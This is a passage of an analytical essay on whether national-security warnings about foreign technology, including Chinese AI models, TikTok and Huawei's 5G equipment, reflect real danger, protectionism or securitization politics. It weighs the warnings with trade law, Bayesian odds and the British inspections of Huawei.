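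The reversal over chip software is weaker evidence of pretence than it looks. Chinese retaliation made the restriction more damaging to keep, and a government that believed in the danger might still drop a measure once it did more harm than the danger itself. The reversal does show that Washington was willing to weigh this particular risk against other interests.

The legal scholar Leo Yu argues that the meaning of national security has expanded, and that American officials now worry less about whether China could steal data than about “whether the United States can sustain its technological preeminence”. If he is right, the word “disguise” is a little unfair to some of them. An official who thinks that losing the AI market to China would endanger the country is sincere in calling a popular Chinese model a security threat, and will do so however well the model behaves. Cotton's letter seems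 to reflect this view.

### Open-source developers

The more immediate worry for people who build on freely available models is that they will lose them because of fear of China. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade blocklists, security warnings and an executive order on open models. *Openness Made All of This Possible*, by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, warned that startups would have to buy from a few closed providers, “with pricing set by the very incumbents advocating for restrictions”. It also argued on security grounds that, because anyone can examine a model whose weights are public, a ban would leave American researchers knowing less about models that the rest of the world kept using.

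Nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump that month through a new group called the Little Tech Association. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* (2026) reports their warning that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that they wanted targeted safeguards instead of broad bans.

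Larger companies joined in with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The letter does not mention China. It acknowledges that open weights carry “real and distinct risks”, since nobody can recall a model after its release, but asks policymakers to avoid “premature restrictions”. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) read it as an attempt to prevent limits that the government might impose over “safety” concerns (his quotation marks).

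These writers also have commercial interests. Startups save money with free models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers that run them, and Nvidia sells the chips. If a commercial interest were enough to discredit Cotton's letter, it would discredit their case too. Their argument about inspection is also limited, because testers can miss a dormant fault.

### What American AI companies asked for in 2025

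Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Companies submitted their warnings and their requests together, and Just Security found concern about China in nearly every response.

OpenAI (2025) made safety, security and trust claims about DeepSeek within a single paragraph. It called DeepSeek “state-subsidized” and “state-controlled”, compared it with Huawei, and wrote that the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate its models. It also wrote that the models gave instructions for crimes such as identity fraud more readily, and linked to a Cisco study. The submission did not mention that OpenAI's own GPT-4o also failed to block most of the attacks in that study.

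OpenAI's requests went well beyond DeepSeek. It wanted relief from state AI laws, counting 781 proposed that year, and the right to train on copyrighted material, without which it said the race with China would be “effectively over”. It suggested that American diplomats judge countries by the size of their potential market and “maximally expand democratic AI systems' market share” among allies. It also proposed security rules for data centres in allied countries, including a ban on Chinese equipment and “models that violate user privacy and create security risks”.

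The day after the filing, the Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) called this a “neo-mercantilist strategy”, meaning one that uses trade to increase state power. It saw a “tiresome trope” being used for the third time, after Huawei and TikTok. It also argued that OpenAI had confused DeepSeek's app, which runs on servers in China, with its model, which anyone can download. This last criticism is sound, because the submission's claim about user data applies only to the app. But the critics went too far in describing the proposal as a ban on Chinese models throughout allied countries. OpenAI listed it among possible rules for data centres, and the wording may cover only models that violate privacy or create security risks.

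Anthropic (2025) made the narrower claim that in its tests DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was plain. It gave no figures. It conceded that R1 had no capabilities that directly threatened national security, and it reported worrying progress towards such capabilities in its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It asked the government to test powerful models whether “foreign or domestic”. The same submission had a section on using export controls to widen the American lead, and it urged Washington to restrict Nvidia's H20, the chip that Chinese officials would call unsafe that summer. In June Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told Congress that Chinese models posed the same risks as American ones but lacked the measures that reduce them.

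Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column on the submissions, pointed out that OpenAI and Meta cited DeepSeek in support of policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. Meta used the Chinese threat to argue against controls on open models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also used security to support its own interests. Its *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* recommended open models for managing information risks because they can run on machines cut off from the internet. The law professor Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that officials and AI firms in both the United States and China “strategically wield national-security rhetoric” to avoid regulation at home. If he is right, the foreign company may not be the main target.

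Platformer read Anthropic's submission as an attempt to get a government uninterested in safety to accept safety testing by calling it national security. If that reading is right, the second view has at least one case backwards, because a safety measure was presented as security policy.

OpenAI's tone later changed. In July 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that “having more models is a good thing”, which Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) interpreted as opposition to a ban. OpenAI also signed the open-weights letter. Chinese models had become more capable since 2025, so the danger OpenAI described had hardly diminished. But the company had since released its own open-weight models, and a broad restriction on such models could have hurt it.

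### How trade law tries to separate the motives

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate against one another's goods. Article XXI of its main agreement, the GATT, excuses any action that a member “considers necessary” to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or if the member takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations. For decades, nobody settled whether a member could just declare that its action qualified.

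A WTO panel first ruled on this in April 2019. Russia had restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. Russia offered no defence on the substance and said the panel had no power to review its invocation of security. The United States agreed, citing an “inherent right” that the panel quotes in the text at Global Trade Relations' *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. No other country that joined the case as a third party took that position, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019). The panel rejected it and set out a test:

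1. The panel itself decides whether a war or emergency existed when the government acted. Ordinary political or economic disputes between countries don't count.
2. The government chooses which security interests are essential, but it must do so in good faith. It may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest, and the further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
3. The measure must have a plausible connection to the interest that the government named.

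Russia passed the test because its conflict with Ukraine was so close to war that the panel asked for little explanation. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis, found obvious economic motives for the restrictions and doubted the good-faith finding. Russia had imposed them in January 2016, the month Ukraine's free trade agreement with the European Union took effect. The panel did not ask which motive mattered more, so its test can fail a government with no plausible security interest but passes one with both kinds of motive. Most disputes about AI products involve both. The good-faith part of the test also gets less scrutiny than the question of whether an emergency exists, as the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) observed.

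Later panels applied the test more strictly. In 2020 one found that Saudi Arabia could plausibly claim security reasons for keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not for declining to prosecute a pirate channel that copied the broadcaster's programmes. In December 2022 panels ruled against the American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which Washington had defended as a security measure. An article published by the Canadian Bar Association had predicted that President Trump's tweets might show bad faith, but the panels didn't reach that question because they found no emergency in international relations. Another panel that month also found no such emergency when it ruled on an American rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong.

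The United States rejected the 2022 rulings and appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges, so the rulings have no legal force. Any other member that loses a case can also block a ruling by appealing, unless it has agreed to another form of appeal. The test is still useful for reasoning about security claims, but it doesn't restrain a large country that wants to ignore it.

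It would apply only partly to AI warnings in any case. Apps and online models probably count as services, which fall under a separate agreement with a nearly identical exception. Trade rules leave governments fairly free to choose what they buy for themselves, so a government might defend a contractor ban like Cotton's without mentioning security. And a warning that forbids nothing would be very hard to challenge, even if it shifted as many sales as a tariff would.

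### Testing the view

The South Korean case shows the main weakness of this view. In April 2025, less than three months after Guo dismissed South Korea's blocks on DeepSeek as politics, the country's privacy regulator reported that the app had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without their consent. The fault was real, even though South Korean firms that make competing chatbots stood to gain from the blocks, as competitors do from any accurate warning about a product.

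Careful proponents reply that their view holds even if the warnings are true. They argue that commercial interest decides which real faults a government publicises and how far the remedy goes beyond the fault. This version is much easier to defend, and evidence can count against it. For example, if the complaint is that an app sends data to China, a ban that also covers copies running on American machines needs another justification. Cotton offers the possibility of backdoors, but he identifies none.

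The view also has trouble explaining how companies lobbied. If American warnings protect American incumbents, it is odd that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all signed a letter against premature restrictions. One reply is that free models help companies that rent out computers and hurt companies that sell access to their own models. Another is that containment serves the state, whatever its companies want. Both may be true. But if supporters of the view switch from protection to containment whenever the companies object, they can explain any warning, and the view predicts nothing.

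TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes Chinese authorities pushing out American chips and AI models over security and privacy concerns, with the strongest warnings coming from the Ministry of State Security. American chip controls came before China's, and Beijing's defenders can say that China is responding to American controls. But that doesn't explain why China blocked Facebook in 2009, years before Washington restricted sales of AI chips.

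This supports the Western critics' view, since they expect every government to use security language this way. It weakens only Beijing's version, in which other countries are the ones that overstretch the idea of security. Beijing's version also has the faults that its supporters find in the warnings. It is easy to call a warning protectionist, and the official who issued it can't prove that sales played no part. Guo could have answered South Korea by explaining where DeepSeek sent its users' prompts.

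## The third view: a warning is a political act, true or not

People who hold the third view treat a warning about a foreign product as an attempt to change what a government is allowed to do, and the attempt can succeed or fail whether or not the product is dangerous. A warning can be accurate, and it can win sales for the speaker's own industry, but neither fact explains why some warnings lead to bans and others have no effect. By 2020 the United States had made much the same case against Huawei to many of its allies. According to *The Securitization of Chinese Technology Companies in the United States of America* (Kartasasmita and Kurnadi, 2020), Australia, Japan and Britain decided to keep the company out of their 5G phone networks, while some European Union countries allowed its equipment outside the core of theirs. Huawei was offering all of them much the same equipment, so people who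 hold this view pay less attention to the product than to the exchange between the official who warns and the people who listen.

People who hold this view rely mainly on securitization theory. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The idea comes from Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), which compares calling something a security problem to betting, making a promise or naming a ship. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. In the same way, an official who calls a matter one of national security claims a special right for the state to use whatever means it needs. Wæver thought officials could easily use this right for their own ends, and that this would be hard to avoid.

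He, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the best-known book of the Copenhagen School.

### What a warning needs in order to work

In the 1998 theory, a speaker argues that something valuable faces a threat to its survival and asks an audience to accept a measure that ordinary rules would not allow. These elements are easy to find in American warnings about TikTok and Chinese warnings about Nvidia's H20 chip.

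| Part | American warnings about TikTok | Chinese warnings about the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Presidents, legislators, the FBI director | The internet regulator, then state media |
| Thing said to be threatened | Americans' data, and later their elections | Chinese users' data and systems |
| Audience | Congress, the courts, the public | Chinese companies that buy chips |
| Exceptional measure | A law that makes the owner sell or leave | Official advice against a legal product |

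Speakers have the most freedom in choosing what to describe as threatened. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests asking whose security is at stake, from what, and who is supposed to provide it. A warning about a foreign chatbot might protect customers' privacy, a company's trade secrets or a ruling party's control over information, and the phrase "national security" covers all of these.

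The original theory also requires the threat to be existential, which for Wæver meant that it would decide whether the state survives as a sovereign state. Very few AI products come close to meeting that test, so an official who wants exceptional powers has a reason to connect an ordinary product to something much larger, as Moolenaar did when he linked a holiday-rental company's chatbot to critical infrastructure. Abiri sees the same thing in debates over AI regulation, where a choice with several reasonable answers becomes a yes-or-no question about survival once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security.

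According to the 1998 book, an issue is securitized “only if and when the audience accepts it as such”, so an official's warning alone is only an attempt. Acceptance matters because most exceptional measures need other people's cooperation: legislators have to pass the law, judges have to uphold it, and buyers have to stop buying. Because a warning needs acceptance, a true one can fail and a false one can succeed, since listeners judge it partly by who is speaking and what they already fear.

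Critics consider the audience's role the vaguest part of the theory. In his 1995 essay, Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", which leaves the audience nothing to decide. Stritzel (2007) criticised the theory for internal tensions of this kind. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the literature, adds that scholars lack clear criteria for telling when an audience has accepted a claim, and that one warning may have several audiences. In its example, the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament, which gave him the permission he needed.

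Obedience can also be mistaken for agreement. The Chinese managers whom the regulator told to cancel orders for Nvidia chips could comply without believing the chips had a backdoor. Their compliance is good evidence that the regulator has power, but not that its warning convinced anyone.

### Security by routine

Other scholars object that the Copenhagen School looks for a dramatic announcement and so misses cases where nobody makes one. The review describes Didier Bigo's studies of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whose daily work led them to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one security problem. They stopped seeing those issues in other ways, such as in terms of social inequality. Another of these scholars, Basaran, found that governments often used ordinary laws to create measures as severe as the waiting zones that hold people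 inside airports. If these scholars are right, an issue can be securitized without an emergency.

Software purchasing is well suited to this slower process. Suppose a bank adds a question about country of origin to its form for approving AI models. An analyst marks Chinese models as high risk because the form has a box for it, and the bank's suppliers copy the form to keep its business. After a few years none of them uses a Chinese model, though no official has warned them and nobody has had to produce evidence.

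Similarly, US officials had been treating Americans' personal data as a security matter for more than two years when President Trump called TikTok's data collection a threat in August 2020. Williams recounts that in January 2018 the US committee that reviews foreign investments blocked a Chinese firm from buying the payments company MoneyGram because of the customer data it would acquire. The committee later made another Chinese firm sell the dating app Grindr. Officials had some reason to treat data this way, since prosecutors had charged four members of the Chinese army with stealing the records of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting agency. But Williams also points out that the thieves did this without any Chinese company owning Equifax.

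### What scholars found in the Chinese cases

Williams wanted to separate American concerns so that each could get its own remedy. Besides the risks in the technology, he identified four sources of distrust: China's strategic ambitions, its subsidies and other economic policies, the lack of legal limits on its government, and its record on human rights and free speech. He thought officials had merged these so thoroughly that data security had become “synonymous with national security”. He proposed a privacy law for all companies, new trade agreements with allies, and investment reviews for the specific risks that such laws miss. Like Remler, he thought Chinese companies could not refuse their government in a security case, but he objected that banning a few of them left most of the problem unsolved.

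When concerns are merged, it is also easy to replace one with another. *Bezpečnostní a politická analýza aplikace TikTok v kontextu USA* (Řezníček, 2026), a master's thesis from Charles University in Prague, follows the American case against TikTok from 2019 to 2024 through executive orders, hearings, intelligence assessments and laws. Řezníček finds three phases. The Trump administration built the first legal framework, the Biden administration took it over and made it more permanent, and along the way the stated concern moved from protecting data to protecting the information environment and elections. Řezníček thinks this change allowed politicians to pass a law against a very popular app. He concludes that the threat took shape gradually and that no single declaration created it.

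The change was partly one of emphasis, because Trump's 2020 order already mentioned disinformation alongside data. The reason for it could also be innocent. TikTok had offered to store American users' data on servers run by the American company Oracle, which would have addressed much of the complaint about data but not the worry about who controls what users see. Documents can show that officials changed their argument, but it is much harder to tell from them whether officials were responding to the remaining danger or looking for a more effective accusation.

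Buzzell, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *Tiktok as a threat to democracy?*, examined the threats people cited as reasons to ban the app and found them underdeveloped, competing and sometimes contradictory. They think this vagueness leads to bad policy because it hides how the alleged influence would work. But vagueness may help a speaker win support, since a parent worried about addiction and a general worried about espionage can both back a ban without agreeing on what is wrong with the app.

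*Beyond the Ban* (Cristiano and Monsees, 2025) compares laws, court rulings and public statements from 2020 to mid-2025. It finds that the EU mainly objects to what TikTok does, such as addictive design and poor handling of election interference, and asks it to reduce the risks, while the United States mainly objects to who controls TikTok and asks for a sale. Officials on both sides compared TikTok to addictive products, but for different purposes. Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, likened the TikTok Lite app to light cigarettes, while Mike Gallagher, the congressman behind the American law, called TikTok "digital fentanyl" and traced it to the Chinese Communist Party. European objections also involved trust, as the European Commission took TikTok off its staff's phones in 2023 over concerns about China.

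Shared words can hide differences like these. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measures which terms appear near "safety" in official AI documents from 2023 to 2025, using a score that is higher when two terms occur together more often than chance would predict. The closest term was "health" (0.52) in EU texts, "robustness" (0.38) in American texts, and "stability" (0.24) in Chinese texts, where the word for safety is *anquan*. A Chinese official who calls an American model unsafe may therefore mean that it could disturb public order, which few European readers would guess. The Chinese result is fairly weak, since "testing" scored almost as high as "stability". The documents also range from a binding EU law to a Chinese diplomatic initiative, which could explain some of the contrast.

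Other researchers explain the warnings by China's actual power. *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024) uses balance-of-threat theory, in which states respond to a rival's resources, proximity, ability to attack and apparent intentions. It interprets Western bans and export controls between 2017 and 2023 as a gradual effort to counter China's growing strength in technology. This explains why the warnings increased as Chinese technology improved, but it explains less well why governments facing the same China warned about different things. The article cites a distinction by Friis and Lysne between the United States, which came to treat China as a threat across the board, and a narrower approach that singles out particular technologies such as 5G. Securitization theory explains that difference more easily, since each government has its own audience to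 persuade.

However, no one can use securitization theory to judge whether a particular warning is true. Wæver said he was not interested in "security" as a sign that refers to something more real. A scholar who studies politicians can leave that question open, but a company choosing a coding tool has to decide whether to believe the warning.

### How much should a warning change a listener's mind?

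Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer in a form simple enough for a pocket calculator. It works with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that a government issued this warning, and the claim is that the product contains a deliberate hidden channel to its maker. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

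Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the channel exists, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A rival government then announces, without details, that the product poses serious security risks. It would very probably say this if the channel existed, so we assume a probability of 0.9. It also has commercial and strategic reasons to say it if there is no channel, so we assume 0.6 in that case. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.111 × 1.5 = 0.167, a probability of about 14%.

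Suppose the government lists the affected versions of the product and publishes a test that anyone can repeat. If the channel exists, the chance of such a warning is only 0.5, because officials might not find the channel or might keep it secret to protect a source. If there is no channel, they could hardly ever publish a working test for one, so we can put the chance at 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 25, which raises the odds to 2.78 and the probability to about 74%.

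Different starting beliefs lead to very different conclusions:

| Belief before | After the vague warning | After the testable warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 14% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | 96% |

Someone who trusts the maker and someone who suspects it can hear the same warning, reason correctly and still disagree. Internet Policy Review's *TikTok ban in the United States* similarly observes that one side's "smoking gun" remains conjecture to the other, and attributes this to the lack of any oversight that both sides accept. With a laboratory that both trusted, they could at least agree on how strongly the evidence supports the warning.

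The government's motive matters because it raises the chance of a false warning. A country with nothing to gain might issue the same vague announcement only 10% of the time when there was no channel. Its warning would then be nine times as likely if there was a channel as if there wasn't, and would raise the listener's belief from 10% to 50%. The rival's warning raises that belief only to 14%. It still raises it, because the rival is more likely to warn when the danger is real, so people who dismiss a warning entirely because it suits the government that issued it are going too far.

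Motive matters much less to the testable warning, because officials wanting a channel to exist won't make the test work on someone else's computer. The bigger weakness is the word "deliberate". A test can show that data leaves the product without showing that anyone meant to hide it, and developers often collect diagnostic data that they describe badly. If such accidents are common, the chance of a testable warning without a deliberate channel might be 0.1 instead of 0.02. The ratio would then fall to 5, and the listener's belief would reach only 36%.

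Repeated warnings should keep raising a reader's belief only if each contains new evidence. Three vague warnings from agencies that investigated the product separately would each multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the belief to 27%. If all three agencies relied on the same file, their warnings would count as one and the belief would be 14%.

The rule also applies when a government gives no warning. A government that would issue the vague warning 90% of the time if the channel existed, and 60% of the time if it did not, would stay silent 10% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. The ratio for silence is 0.25, which lowers the listener's belief that the channel exists from 10% to under 3%. So when a government accuses foreign products readily, its silence about one product is stronger evidence than its warnings about others, provided it has examined that product and has no secret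 to protect.

### Four checks

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real warning, but a listener can still look for the things that would change them. Four questions help.

*Can outsiders test the claim?* This question makes the largest difference in the example. Outsiders can test the Chinese notice about Claude Code, but the regulator that summoned Nvidia published no mechanism they could look for. An agency that has to protect a source can still let an independent laboratory repeat its test. But the Internet Governance Project's *TikTok and US national security* describes a limit to testing. A technical assessment covers an app's code, whereas national security depends on political and military capabilities and their effects.

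*Does the speaker risk anything by giving the warning?* Officials who warn against equipment that their own phone companies have already installed will have to answer for the cost of replacing it. Officials who warn against a product that few citizens use, and that a domestic firm also sells, risk almost nothing. Suppose the chance that officials give a high-risk warning is 0.7 if the channel exists and 0.2 if it doesn't. The ratio is 3.5, so the warning raises the listener's belief that the channel exists from 10% to 28%, twice the level after the vague, low-risk warning.

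A warning shows sincerity only if the officials who issue it really do lose something by it themselves, since they can be careless with other people's money. CNAS's *Beyond Bans* (2025) notes that the American government had spent five years threatening to ban TikTok unless its owner sold it, and had never followed through. Judges caused some of that delay, but officials lose little by making a threat that nobody carries out. Even when they do lose something by issuing a warning, this mainly shows that they believe it, and they may be wrong.

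*Does the speaker apply the same standard at home?* British inspectors found serious flaws in Huawei's software engineering, but Williams observes that few if any of its competitors had faced the same scrutiny. The inspection is therefore only weak evidence that a rival's code was better. The Atlantic Council compared several of TikTok's alleged dangers with the rest of the market. It found that the threat of legal control by China was real, but that other risks were not specific to the app, because brokers openly sell Americans' data and the Chinese Communist Party has also run influence campaigns on American-owned platforms. Applying the same standard to other companies therefore strengthens the case for distrusting TikTok because of Chinese control, but weakens the case for singling it out over data.

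Thibaut (2025), in *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry*, argues that concentrating on Chinese risks leaves flaws in the American technology sector unaddressed. Williams proposed rules based on “principles—not nationalities”. The EU's law on very large online platforms comes closer to this than the American law on TikTok, because the EU law covers American companies too. A government can still reasonably treat a rival state differently from a friendly one when its claim is about who gives the maker orders, but it has much less justification for doing so when the claim is about how the product behaves.

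Officials who believe a product is dangerous should be reluctant to drop their warning about it in a trade deal. Suppose the government in the example would drop its vague warning in return for an unrelated concession 20% of the time if the channel existed and 50% of the time if it didn't. If it drops the warning, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, and the listener's belief that the channel exists falls from 14% to about 6%. If it refuses the deal, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, and the belief rises to about 21%.

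This check depends on what the government gave up. In 2018 Washington lifted a ban on American sales to the Chinese equipment maker ZTE after the company paid a $1 billion penalty. The ban was a punishment for breaking American sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Governments routinely settle such cases for money, so lifting it did little to discredit later warnings that ZTE's equipment was a security risk. Cristiano and Monsees report that President Trump offered to cut tariffs on China if Beijing approved the sale of TikTok's American business. The sale was supposed to remove the security danger, so Trump was offering a trade concession to get the remedy. Giving up the sale in exchange for Chinese purchases of soybeans would have damaged the American case much more.

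## Does it matter that no backdoor was shown? Huawei's network equipment

The House intelligence committee's 2012 warning about Huawei changed little at first. *Huawei, 5G and Security* (Friis and Lysne, 2021) describes how Western governments still hoped that trade would make China more open, while European phone companies kept buying Huawei's equipment and were mostly happy with it. The Trump administration gave up that hope. In 2018 the United States banned Huawei and ZTE equipment from its armed forces, and in May 2019 it added Huawei to the Entity List, an export blacklist.

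Phone companies were by then choosing suppliers for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Engineers designed 5G to carry phone calls, emergency services, factory robots and huge numbers of sensors over a single network, so a spy or saboteur inside it could do more harm than in a 4G network. From 2019 American officials pressed allied governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks.

Only some of the American officials' arguments were about the equipment. They said that China's 2017 intelligence law could force Huawei to help with spying or sabotage. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, told an Italian newspaper that Huawei's investments were “predatory actions”, subsidised by the Chinese state for the benefit of its security services. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, warned in 2020 that countries choosing Huawei could jeopardise the sharing of American intelligence. That threat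 would have given allies a reason to avoid Huawei even if its equipment had been safe.

Robert O'Brien, the US national security adviser, said in February 2020 that the United States had evidence that Huawei could secretly access information in networks it had built. American officials showed intelligence to some allies but did not publish a mechanism that outsiders could test. Many allies hesitated to ban Huawei. R Street (2020), a Washington think tank, found this unsurprising because Huawei's products were often cheaper than those of its Nordic competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, and a full ban would be economically and politically damaging.

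Huawei responded by offering to let outsiders inspect its products. It had let British officials oversee inspections since 2010, and in 2018 it announced a laboratory in Germany where phone companies and regulators could read its source code. It also promised to resist any government order to share information, though Chatham House's *Who’s Afraid of Huawei?* (2019) questioned whether Chinese law would let it do so. Opening its code was the better reply because others could check the results.

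### What the British inspectors found

The inspectors worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, but its roughly 40 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products mattered to national security. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

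The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied for several years, and in its *2016 Annual Report* it told the government that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been sufficiently reduced. In 2018 it began to offer only “limited assurance”, for reasons given in its *Annual Report 2019*. That year the inspectors evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. They found default passwords, weak encryption, and coding errors that could let an outsider crash the equipment. Some faults they had already reported reappeared in newer versions.

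The inspectors also could not be sure they were inspecting the right code. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the machine code that runs on the equipment. Inspectors can learn about the network from source code only if they can show that it produces the machine code running there. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that in 2018 they couldn't show this. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, they were able to do so for eight product builds in 2019. But that year Britain's four operators were running five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each one.

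The most serious discovery of 2019 was a set of critical flaws in Huawei equipment that connects homes and offices to fixed networks. British operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to protect themselves. Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major one in the process. That year the NCSC also delayed giving Huawei the details of at least one vulnerability until British operators could deal with it.

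In both reports, the NCSC said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, and blamed poor engineering. This is strong evidence against treating the several hundred flaws as backdoors, since it comes from an intelligence agency with access to the code and little reason to flatter Huawei. But the NCSC was talking only about the defects the inspectors had found, and did not say that Huawei's equipment contained no backdoor. IT World Canada pointed out that the board did not say in its 2021 report whether the inspectors had found any backdoors.

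Poor engineering is a security problem too, because any attacker who learns of a flaw can use it, whether they work for China, Russia or a criminal gang. The NCSC knew of no one exploiting these flaws in Britain. It also said the inspections had made Huawei's defects fairly well understood there.

### Britain changes its mind

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the base stations in a 5G network. Operators had to keep Huawei's equipment out of the core, which controls the network, and away from nuclear and military sites. Critics at home and abroad accused ministers of trading security for cheap equipment. The Diplomat's *5G and Huawei* (2020) traced the dispute to a deeper disagreement over whether engineers could manage the risk Huawei posed or whether China's political system made the company incompatible with Western networks. The British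 government had treated the risk as manageable since the inspection centre opened.

Less than six months later it reversed the decision. On 14 July 2020 ministers told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had installed. Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, told Parliament that the January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

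The government's stated reason was an American rule of May 2020, which extended export controls to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* says the NCSC feared that it and the inspectors could no longer give enough assurance about some of the new products. This technical worry was plausible, because the inspectors had already begun examining equipment with substituted parts in late 2019 and had found that it would take more work to reach the same confidence. The United States had also put the inspection centre on its Entity List, as part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which delayed some of the tools the inspectors needed.

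So the United States had helped to create the security problem that Britain gave as its reason for the reversal. Friis and Lysne report that cynical observers credited political pressure more than any new assessment, and the Guardian reported that British officials had privately told Huawei much the same. Both explanations can be true, because the sanctions made the equipment harder to inspect whatever Washington's purpose was. The faults in Huawei's code did not prompt the reversal, since they were already known in January and the oversight board had no say in either decision. During 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the inspectors reported, although the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of the company's engineering.

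China's ambassador in London, Liu Xiaoming, questioned whether Britain could still offer foreign companies a fair market and warned of “consequences” if it treated China as a hostile country.

### Why inspection could not settle the question

Countries that distrust each other have often traded, even in weapons. Friis and Lysne explain that inspection made this possible, since a buyer who can examine the goods doesn't have to trust the seller. They argue that, for several reasons, this doesn't work for 5G equipment.

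Backdoors are hard to find partly because the systems are so large. Friis and Lysne cite an estimate that a full analysis of the Windows operating system would take 35 to 350 person-years of error-free work, and a phone network also contains chips with billions of components. Tools that detect viruses mostly compare a suspect system with a healthy one, but no healthy copy exists if the maker put the harmful code in from the start. Inspectors could instead watch for information leaking out while the equipment runs, but a slow enough leak can be impossible to detect and still do a lot of damage. Watching for sabotage works better, but the network is already down by the time anyone notices it.

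Updates make all of this harder, since each new version restarts the analysis and operators can't refuse the ones that repair security holes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks each of 100 suppliers has a 20% chance of hiding a deliberate backdoor, and that years of inspection under these conditions would catch a backdoor 40% of the time. On average, 20 suppliers have a backdoor, and inspectors catch 8 and miss 12. The other 80 have nothing to find, so 92 suppliers pass, 12 of which have a backdoor. A clean result therefore lowers the official's suspicion from 20% to about 13%, by the same reasoning as the odds calculation in the discussion of warnings as political acts.

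The result depends heavily on the invented 40% detection rate. If inspectors caught 90% of backdoors, a clean result would lower the suspicion to about 2%, and Huawei's offer of openness would have almost fully answered it. If they caught only 10%, perhaps because they couldn't match the source code to the equipment, the suspicion would fall only to 18%. A clever maker could also disguise a backdoor as an ordinary coding mistake. Inspectors might then find it and have it fixed without learning it was deliberate, so the British centre may have made networks safer in ways that its reports could not show.

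In December 2021 Bloomberg, relying largely on former officials, reported that a 2012 Huawei software update at an Australian telecoms company had carried code that copied communications to China and then deleted itself. The officials blamed Chinese agents among Huawei's technicians. This is the nearest thing to a public example of a deliberate channel, but Huawei denied the story and no government has published the code. If the account is accurate, inspecting the equipment before purchase would not have found the code.

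Governments responded to these limits by assessing the supplier instead. In May 2019, 32 countries met in Prague and agreed on 5G security principles that advised governments to consider a foreign state's influence over a supplier, including that state's “model of governance”. The text named neither China nor Huawei. The EU followed in January 2020 with a “toolbox” of voluntary measures, which let each member state exclude suppliers it considered risky.

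This change made it easier to act without evidence of wrongdoing, but it did not show that excluding Huawei would make networks secure. Researchers at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2020) accepted that suspicion of Huawei was reasonable, but thought that better encryption, spare capacity and a mix of suppliers would protect networks more than a ban, which would mainly reduce dependence on China. Another paper from the institute argued that China could shut down Europe's 5G networks with or without a ban. TechNode (2019) had already complained that the debate confused network security with technological dependence, which need different policies.

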